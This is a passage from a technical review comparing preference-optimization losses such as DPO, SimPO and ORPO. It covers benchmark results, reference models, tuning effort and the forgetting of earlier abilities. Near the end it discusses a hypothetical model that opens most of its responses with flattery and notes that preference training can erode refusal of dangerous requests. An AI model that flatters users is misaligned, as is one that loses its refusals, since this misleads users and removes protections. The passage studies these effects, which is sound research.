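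They then tested two variants of DPO's loss that changed only the reference. One removed it. The other scored a response y by how probable it makes the prompt x, p(x | y). By Bayes' rule, this equals π(y | x)p(x)/p(y), and p(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. This variant is therefore DPO with p(y), the response's probability without the prompt, as the reference. They used the SFT model to compute p(y). The table shows the best result for each loss with Mistral-7B.

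| Reference | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 359 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.6 | 60.2% | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.8 | 69.7% | 745 |

DPO performed best, and the loss with the best ranking accuracy again had the lowest win rate. The bare loss's changes to the probability of the end token also differed less between good and bad responses, which is consistent with its very long outputs.

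DPO also beat ORPO when β was 0.01, but was slightly behind when β was 0.1. The comparison uses ORPO's score of 14.7 on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, which was obtained under comparable conditions. Liu and colleagues didn't tune ORPO themselves or test SimPO, so their experiments show that using a reference works better than removing it without a replacement, but not whether it works better than SimPO's length normalization and target margin.

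### A stronger reference model

The reference doesn't have to be the starting model. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger chat models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.6 and 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best score over all values of β.

| Model being trained | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
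| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model being trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models must be compatible, perhaps through similar architecture or pretraining data. They don't need the same tokenizer, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covered only four combinations and the gain for Tulu-2-7B was less than one point.

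In both successful combinations, the best β was 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best value when the model was its own reference. Such a large β makes sense if the policy should stay close to a better model. If the policy's starting gap on a pair differs from the reference's by 10, a β of 1 also gives that pair an initial weight of almost 0 or almost 1, so the reference largely determines which pairs the policy learns from.

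Even the best result has limited practical value. Mistral-7B rose to 20.3, just under the score of the reference model used in its training, so a developer with access to that reference model could have used it instead.

### Pairwise losses and a separate supervised stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods under a common procedure in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They first compared ORPO's single-stage training from the base model with versions that start after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback.

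| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then full ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then ORPO's odds-ratio term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving the supervised term into its own stage raised ORPO to about DPO's level. Full ORPO, which keeps that term in its loss, did no better starting from an SFT model than from the base model. Meng and colleagues kept the term when they compared ORPO with DPO in the SimPO paper, so ORPO's worse results there are only weak evidence that a reference model helps. They saw a similar effect with SimPO in a later Llama-3-Instruct experiment, where adding a supervised term cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4, although the term helped on some tasks outside chat.

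For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues used ORPO's odds-ratio term after a supervised stage and gave it its own β. They divide the eight methods by how the loss uses the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the dispreferred response's score down. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by its odds, but ORPO is pairwise, with the preference term −log σ(s_w − s_l), and ASFT is pointwise, with −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l). Here s_w and s_l are the log odds of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

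The table groups their AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3.1 8B by this division and by whether the method uses a reference model. The supervised model scored 10.3 before preference training.

| | With a reference model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | DPO 26.8, IPO 28.2 | SimPO 27.7, ORPO 28.3 |
| Pointwise | APO-Zero 23.2, NCA 23.2, Cal-DPO 23.2 | ASFT 20.8 |

Pairwise methods average 27.5 with a reference and 28.0 without, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more than 4 points. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the split into pairwise and pointwise separates the scores best, which gives a p-value of 0.014. The same gap appeared with Mistral-7B, where IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score and SimPO the best Arena-Hard score. It shrank with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where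 all eight methods scored between 10.3 and 11.4. On Reddit summaries, an easier task, seven of the eight won more than 90 percent of their comparisons.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Some prompts have higher scores than others for both good and bad responses. A pointwise loss trains the model to correct these differences between prompts, while a pairwise loss trains it only to order the responses within each pair. In a toy experiment with very small networks, pairwise losses did better when the data had this bias and the network was large enough to learn the task but not so large that the task was easy.

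The losses that produced the better chat models also allow likelihood displacement, because they ignore these levels.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly understates how well the pairwise methods did. For Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO and ORPO were about 2 points ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard, with overlapping confidence intervals. ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length adjustment was 28.6%, compared with 23.7% for DPO.

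A reference seemed to help when the starting model was weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from SFT models trained on 1 to 100 percent of about 208,000 conversations. With 1 to 5 percent of the data, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. With 10 percent, all the methods came close to the scores they reached with the full data. The experiments reused settings tuned on the full data, so the reference-free methods may have needed different settings for a weaker starting model.

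They also measured KL divergence from the SFT model on text the trained models wrote. At high β, the divergence stayed near zero for the reference-based methods but not for the odds-ratio methods, since no term in the odds-ratio loss ties the model to the SFT model.

### Tuning effort, response length and data

These papers disagree partly because they tuned different methods more carefully. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every method. At each rate, they could choose among 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, four values of λ for ORPO, and three values of β for DPO, the smallest of which was 0.01. On the same datasets, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best with β at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B. The DPO models in the SimPO paper might therefore have done better with a smaller β.

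For Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO more than SimPO. They tried six values of β and three learning rates for DPO, but only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β for SimPO.

No single β gives a method a fair test in every setting. Across the six settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, the best value ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.5 to 20 for SimPO. The best β probably also depends on the amount of training. A β of 0.005 worked best for their Mistral-7B model but badly for Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of 32, or about 6,000 updates, while Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass in batches of 128, or fewer than 500, so a weak constraint had more time to do damage in Liu and colleagues' runs.

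Learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. When Meng and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B with SimPO, the model scored 38.8 on AlpacaEval 2 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 44.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7 at 10⁻⁶, though the highest rate hurt performance outside chat. This 15-point spread is more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO.

Response length is a further confound on Arena-Hard, which has no length adjustment. SimPO's lead over DPO there follows the difference in length closely:

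| | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's response length compared with DPO's | +25% | +11% | +4% | −5% |
| SimPO's lead in points | 7.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards length, though four settings are too few to establish a cause. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, CPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.6, with responses about 50 percent longer than SimPO's. Length doesn't explain SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 unless the adjustment for length is inadequate. SimPO also kept a small lead over DPO in the Llama-3-Instruct setting, even though its answers were shorter.

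Training on responses the model wrote itself (on-policy data) could also affect the comparison. The reference model's log-probability gaps between chosen and rejected responses tend to be small on such data, so removing the reference should matter less. But SimPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was about the same in the two Instruct settings, which used on-policy data (4.9 points), as in the two Base settings, which did not (5.1 points). The starting models also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the data.

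Better preference labels improved both methods by more than SimPO's lead over DPO. When Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a better reward model choosing the preferred and dispreferred responses, DPO's length-adjusted score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. Without the length adjustment, the two methods now tied at 47.5.

With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, SimPO scored 72.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 67.8. On Arena-Hard they were almost level, with 59.1 for SimPO and 58.9 for DPO. SimPO training also raised the Gemma model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This is good evidence that training really improved the model, but it isn't a comparison with DPO, because Meng and colleagues submitted only their best model.

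### Training on mathematics

A program can check the final answer to a mathematical problem, so no judge is needed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six sets of problems.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
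| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| ORPO's odds-ratio term | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |

DPO scored 1.3 points higher than SimPO at both sizes, the reverse of the chat results. ORPO's odds-ratio term matched DPO at the larger size without a reference, so SimPO's deficit probably comes from something in its loss other than the missing reference. SimPO's best β was 20, the highest value in the search, and a higher one might have closed some of the gap.

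A second mathematical comparison gives less consistent results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes on the GSM8K training problems, using pairs the models generated. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test.

| Parameters | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
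| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst preference method at the three smaller model sizes and the best at the largest. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but much of it comes from answer format. The scoring accepts only answers in a set format, which is why the 3-billion-parameter model starts so low. With looser matching, it scores 62.9 percent. At 7 billion parameters, looser matching lowers SimPO's score to about 81 percent and raises the score of plain supervised fine-tuning from 76 to about 80, so most of SimPO's lead came from the format of its answers.

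The study also ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, although Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With these settings, the gradient weight, σ(γ − m), barely changes as the policy learns to favor the preferred response. It is 0.62 when the policy favors neither response, and still 0.60 when a typical token in the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as one in the dispreferred response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.27. This makes SimPO close to unlikelihood training, whose constant weight led to meaningless text in the original DPO experiments. SimPO's poor results at small sizes are therefore weak evidence about the method as its developers intended it.

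Li then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, five times each. No loss beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. Reference-free losses came both first (ORPO, at 53.9 percent) and last (SimPO, at 38.2). CPO scored 51.4 percent and DPO 49.8. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO wasn't significant, so the test could easily have missed smaller real differences. The supervised term that held ORPO back in chat may explain its first place here, because supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4 percent in the main comparison.

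### What developers recommend and use

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for developers with moderate computing resources and reasonable preference data. They say it consistently outperforms DPO, but their evidence is the SimPO paper, and the later comparisons don't support "consistently". They recommend DPO instead when the data is diverse and of high quality and the reference model is well calibrated for the domain, and this advice is easier to defend. They also cite a finding that better preference data improved results by 8 percent, while replacing DPO with reinforcement learning added 2.5 percent.

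Two prominent open recipes, both from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the reference. Tülu 3 (2024) used DPO with length-normalized log-probabilities, which its developers chose after it did better than standard DPO and SimPO on their benchmarks. This loss combines DPO's reference with length normalization, the part of SimPO that mattered most in the Mistral experiments. Olmo 3 (2025) also used DPO and focused on the data, pairing responses from a large model with responses from a much smaller one so that each pair would differ clearly in quality.

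## What happens to earlier abilities and behavior when the reference is removed?

DPO often damages abilities the model already had, such as solving mathematical problems or refusing dangerous requests, even with its reference model in place, so removing the reference does less additional harm than one might expect. The reference might still matter more for these abilities than for performance on chat benchmarks, which measure the skill that preference training targets.

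### Mathematics falls while knowledge scores hold

Meng and colleagues ran one of the broadest side-by-side tests in 2024. They took the models from their four chat settings and tested them on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. Besides the methods already described, they included four others:

- KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. It compares each response's implicit reward with an estimate of the policy's KL from the reference.
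- R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO.
- SLiC-HF applies the SLiC loss to the policy's own log-probabilities and adds a supervised term.
- RRHF works like SLiC-HF but averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no target margin.

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| | Reference | Supervised term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
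|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | Yes | No | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| IPO | Yes | No | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | Yes | No | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | No | No | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
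| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| RRHF | No | Yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

On GSM8K, DPO and SimPO ended within a point of each other on Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, but SimPO finished 5 and 7 points lower in the other two settings. Averaged over all four, DPO lost 8 points and SimPO lost 11. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the sampling error on each score is a little over one point. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, because each score comes from a single run.

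MMLU scores hardly changed, staying within 1.7 points of the starting score in every setting with both DPO and SimPO. Scores mostly rose on ARC, a set of science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

Mathematics may be more fragile because every step of a written solution has to be right. If a solution has ten steps and the reliability of each falls from 98 to 94 percent, the chance of an error-free solution falls from 82 to 54 percent. A multiple-choice question requires only that the right option still score higher than the wrong ones.

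Meng and colleagues suggest likelihood displacement as another cause, since it hinders learning from pairs of mathematical solutions that differ in a single token. It is a weaker explanation for why training on general chat data would erode a skill the model already had.

### Does a supervised term protect more than a reference?

At first sight, a supervised term preserves GSM8K scores better than a reference model does. Scores fell by more than 5 points in 10 of 16 results for the four reference-based methods, but in only one of 16 for the four methods with a supervised term. SimPO, which has neither a reference model nor a supervised term, fell by more than 5 points in all four settings.

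RRHF has a supervised term, yet its arithmetic score on Mistral-Base fell from 28.1 to 4.8, the worst result of all. Its ARC score also dropped by 6 points, so the damage went beyond arithmetic. RRHF lost less than 3 points in each of the other settings, which suggests a badly chosen hyperparameter or a failed run. But the supervised term could also have contributed. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, RRHF's ranking loss is zero and only the supervised term is left. That term pulls the policy toward the preferred responses in the dataset, which can be very different from what the starting model would write.

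KTO, which has a reference but no supervised term, gained 10 points on Mistral-Base but lost 12 on Llama-3-Instruct.

A more serious problem with crediting the supervised term is that a method can preserve a model's old abilities simply by changing the model very little. On Llama-3-Instruct, the methods that preserved math ability also improved chat less. The four with a supervised term gained between 1 and 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO gained 14 and SimPO 19. Across the nine methods, the correlation between the chat gain and the GSM8K loss is 0.91, or 0.89 when a better reward model chooses the pairs.

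The correlation is weaker for Llama-3-Base, at about 0.6, and weaker still for Mistral-Base, at about 0.2. The fairest comparison is on Mistral-Base, where ORPO and DPO had almost the same chat score, but ORPO solved 42 percent of the GSM8K problems and DPO only 22 percent. In the later Llama-3-Instruct experiment, the supervised term lowered SimPO's chat score but raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1, which was still below the model's score of 68.7 before training. The supervised term seems to help with mathematics, though part of its apparent advantage comes from weaker preference learning.

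None of these methods combines a reference with a supervised term. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested that combination on Qwen3.5-4B, using length-normalized DPO. The preference pairs taught the model to call the right software tool and to write detailed answers about company filings. Yuan trained eight models with different random seeds and tested three tasks:

| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy |
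|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | No | −0.6 points |
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | No | −30 points |

One ability collapsed even though both safeguards were in place. The supervised term appears to have worked as intended, since the preferred responses stayed about as likely as before. More than 96 percent of the growth in the margin came from making the dispreferred responses less likely. Yuan suggests that the categorizing task suffered most because it requires only a label, whereas most preferred responses were about 200 words long. With only three tasks, this is a guess. The damage might also have been worse without the supervised term, but Yuan ran no control to test this.

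### How much depends on the learning rate

After releasing their Llama-3 models, Meng and colleagues heard from users that scores on GSM8K and MMLU had dropped. To investigate, they ran the learning-rate comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier and tested the models with ZeroEval, a test suite that gives them no worked examples.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
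| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO raised chat performance by almost 19 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.5. Doubling the rate raised chat performance by 9 more points and lowered GSM8K by another 20. Neither run used a reference model, so its absence can't explain the difference between them.

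In the larger comparison, SimPO's Llama-3-Instruct run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same rate that caused the damage here. Meng and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each method, presumably based on chat scores, so some of the differences in retention may reflect the learning rate rather than the loss function.

The amount of forgetting also depends on the starting model. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO raised GSM8K from 87.4 to 88.5 and the best SimPO model raised it to 88.0, but both lowered MMLU by half a point. Changing SimPO's learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues don't know why Gemma 2 largely kept its earlier abilities and Llama 3 did not.

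Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model lose more knowledge than the preference training that follows it. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with four methods, starting from either an SFT model or the base model. The SFT model scored 60.9 on MMLU.

| | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, starting from the SFT model | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
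| MMLU, starting from the base model | 63.1 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| MT-Bench, starting from the SFT model | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| MT-Bench, starting from the base model | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |

CPO uses no reference model, yet its MMLU score was within a point of the other methods' scores, with or without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Skipping supervised fine-tuning changed every method's MMLU score by about 3 points. It made chat scores much worse for DPO and IPO but only slightly worse for CPO, probably because CPO's supervised term partly replaced the missing stage.

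### Tests that teach a skill first

A cleaner way to measure retention is to teach a model something, train it on unrelated preferences and test it again. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* describes two such tests. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HellaSwag for one and on mathematical problems for the other, then trained both models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless conversation.

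| | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

DPO and IPO lowered the model's scores on all three tests, even though their reference was the model that had just learned the skill. On MATH, DPO lowered the score by about a quarter. This is consistent with the loss, which compares the policy with the reference only on the HH-RLHF responses, not on mathematical solutions.

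The third method, maximum preference optimization (MPO), has no reference model and did much better. But it keeps training on the supervised data throughout, so it was still training on HellaSwag and mathematics while DPO and IPO were not. The researchers didn't train DPO on the same extra data, so the result shows that rehearsal helps, but not that a reference-free preference loss forgets less.

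Another experiment in the paper removes the reference without replacing it. MPO's preference loss begins as the bare reference-free loss with β = 1, and can later switch to a version that gives less weight to pairs the policy ranks badly. After training on HH-RLHF, the model averaged 62.0 percent on 14 benchmarks, up from 58.3 percent beforehand and the same as DPO. But almost all of these benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, so they would miss the rambling outputs that Liu and colleagues got from the bare loss.

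Li found similarly little change in a comparison that included SimPO. After training on GSM8K problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models were all within 0.3 points of the starting model's average on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (which tests working out what a pronoun refers to). SimPO scored lowest, 0.3 points below the starting model. At 7 billion parameters, the methods differed by at most 0.7 points. Li's conclusion that the choice of method is irrelevant outside the training task goes too far, because all three tests are multiple-choice, and Meng and colleagues found the large losses in written mathematics.

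### Earlier preferences under sequential DPO

Preference training can also weaken preferences learned in an earlier round. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. The second stage used the model from the first as its reference, so if DPO's reference preserved earlier preferences, it should have done so here.

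Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favored the better response by more than the original model did, so 50 percent means no net change. The table shows accuracy for the objective that came first.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
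| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The first preference weakened by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight sequences but never disappeared. The gains on UltraFeedback are weak evidence of retention. Training on honesty alone had already raised instruction-following accuracy to 86 percent, so the second stage mostly trained the same ability further.

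Averages can hide such losses. When training on PKU-SafeRLHF targeted helpfulness first and then harmlessness, the average helpfulness margin doubled even though helpfulness accuracy fell by 10 points. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives were almost exactly at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so the second objective probably does not undo the first by pushing the parameters in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, a small step along one gradient leaves the other objective unchanged on average. The forgetting probably builds up over many steps, or affects particular pairs in ways that cancel in the average. The measurement covers only the roughly 1 percent of parameters that they trained. Every run used DPO, so the study does not show whether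 a method without a reference would cause more forgetting.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that forgetting depends on how far a model drifts from its starting point. It measures drift as the forward KL from the starting model to the trained model, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can compute this without knowing which old abilities are at risk. If the proposal is right, the case for some kind of constraint on drift is stronger, whether or not DPO's loss supplies it.

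The first test used a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training taught it to label a digit with any digit of the same parity, so "2" was an acceptable answer for an 8. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about clothing. A curve based on forward KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and one based on reverse KL explained 93 percent. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34 and 58 percent.

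The researchers also worked out which acceptable labels would move the network least and trained it on those. The network forgot less than with any other method, including reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled how far the network moved.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was looser in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning produced a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty.

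For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, using many different wordings, and one of those correct wordings has a probability of 0.05. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can reach full accuracy by doubling the probability of every correct wording, which gives a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.7 nats. Supervised training on only that one wording also reaches full accuracy, but with a reverse KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats.

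In the study's test of SimPO on the science questions, the preferred responses came from the supervised data and the dispreferred ones were wrong answers from another model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning and moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did. An online method that trained only on the model's own correct answers had similar results to reinforcement learning, so the source of the data seems to matter more than whether the loss makes bad responses less likely.

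This experiment provides only limited evidence about SimPO itself. The loss printed in the paper has no length normalization, so it is the bare reference-free loss with β and the target margin both equal to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test DPO on the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a reference would have helped.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about data but are less convinced about KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on the others, which included two safety datasets. The table gives the drops for Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

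| Trained on | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following. The link between KL and forgetting also didn't always hold in their experiments. So an explicit penalty may be unnecessary when the training data already keeps the model close to where it started. A penalty can also be insufficient, since even a very strong one didn't restore lost reading skills in the earlier InstructGPT experiments.

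Supervised training on correct answers that the model had generated once, before training began, still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. The pairs in the SimPO paper's Instruct settings also came from the starting model in a single batch. This may help explain why DPO and SimPO could lose 18 or 19 points on GSM8K in one of those settings, though supervised fine-tuning is only a rough guide to how preference losses behave.

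It is therefore still unclear whether DPO's reference reduces forgetting by reducing drift. To test this directly, researchers could train models on the same pairs with and without the reference, then compare the forward KL and earlier abilities of models with equal chat scores.

### Lost ability or changed answer style?

A model's score can drop even if it keeps the ability being tested. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO, KTO and R-DPO lowered scores on commonsense questions. In some cases the model gave the text of an option instead of the required label, and in others it apologized and said it didn't know. The paper treats both as forgetting. The first looks more like a change of format, since the model may well have picked the right option. The second could be a lost ability or new caution, and we can't tell which from the score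 alone.

Yuan's extraction task shows that format can greatly affect measured accuracy. Partway through training, accuracy was 62 percent when scored by exact match, but 99 percent when "Item 1" and "1" were counted as the same section. In the categorizing task, invalid labels rose sharply for a while and then declined, but valid labels that were wrong kept increasing, so part of the accuracy loss was not due to format.

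The GSM8K losses in the SimPO paper are harder to classify. Meng and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in chat templates contributed. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's, and a test that formats prompts differently can make a chat model look worse than it is. But the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SimPO at the highest learning rate also did badly on ZeroEval, which poses the questions differently.

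The SimPO model that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 lost half a point on MMLU when the prompt contained five worked examples. A model with the same AlpacaEval 2 score, almost certainly the same one, lost 7 points on ZeroEval's version of MMLU, which gives no examples. The model probably still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it without examples, which is a real loss for a user who asks a plain question.

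Researchers can separate the possibilities by rescoring the same answers with looser matching, adding worked examples to the prompt, or briefly retraining the model on the old task. If a few dozen examples restore a skill that originally took thousands to learn, preference training made the skill harder to elicit but didn't erase it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt brought back apparently forgotten abilities.

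### Truthfulness, refusal, calibration and diversity

Truthfulness is the one behavior for which the SimPO paper compares all the methods. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 53.1 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 50.7 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
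| ORPO | 47.9 | 66.3 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| CPO | 47.1 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Removing the reference did no visible harm here, as SimPO scored higher than DPO in three of the four settings. Meng and colleagues think UltraFeedback may contain examples that reward truthful answers, in which case the scores reflect new learning more than retention. This version of the test scores the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers, so a model could improve on it and still invent facts when writing freely.

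Refusal matters more for safety, but there is less evidence about it. DPO can undo it even with a reference, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained models on pairs of similar refusals. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues say only that the method doesn't explicitly consider safety, that UltraFeedback focuses on helpfulness, and that safety needs further study. Their benchmarks include no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of behavior with safety datasets, but only after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Bhandari and colleagues measured preferences for harmless answers among fixed responses, which doesn't show what the model would write.

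None of these retention studies measures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether it has changed. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of MMLU questions correctly and gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.6. If training raises that average to 0.95 while accuracy stays at 60 percent, the MMLU score is unchanged, but the model's confidence no longer reflects how often it is wrong. Calibration is especially worth checking for SimPO, because Meng and colleagues suspect that a large target margin harms it.

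Output diversity is just as poorly tested. Most of the tests above record one answer per question or compare fixed options, so a model that could answer each question in only one way could still score well. Theory doesn't clearly predict the effect on diversity either. The reference-free loss in its basic form corresponds to an objective with an entropy bonus, but training on fixed pairs never computes that bonus. A simple first test would be to draw 50 responses to each prompt before and after training and compare how much they vary.

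### Do unwanted habits survive as well?

Retaining old behavior is only desirable when that behavior was good. The SFT model in the earlier example opens 90% of its responses with flattery. If the two responses in every pair are equally flattering, the preference data contains no direct signal about this habit. Both DPO and SimPO might leave it unchanged, or change it by accident as they update shared parameters.

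If some pairs differ only in flattery and the labels split evenly, the methods should give different results. As with any uninformative labels, DPO would keep the nine-to-one ratio of flattering to non-flattering responses, while the loss without a reference would even it out. Removing the reference would therefore weaken the habit of flattery even though the labels don't discourage it, and it would weaken a good habit in the same way.

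Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model to have a harmless but recognizable habit, such as ending answers with a particular phrase. They would then train copies of that model with DPO, DPO without the reference, SimPO and ORPO, and tune them to similar chat scores. Counting how often the copies use the phrase in answers to new prompts would show how much of the habit remains in their output.

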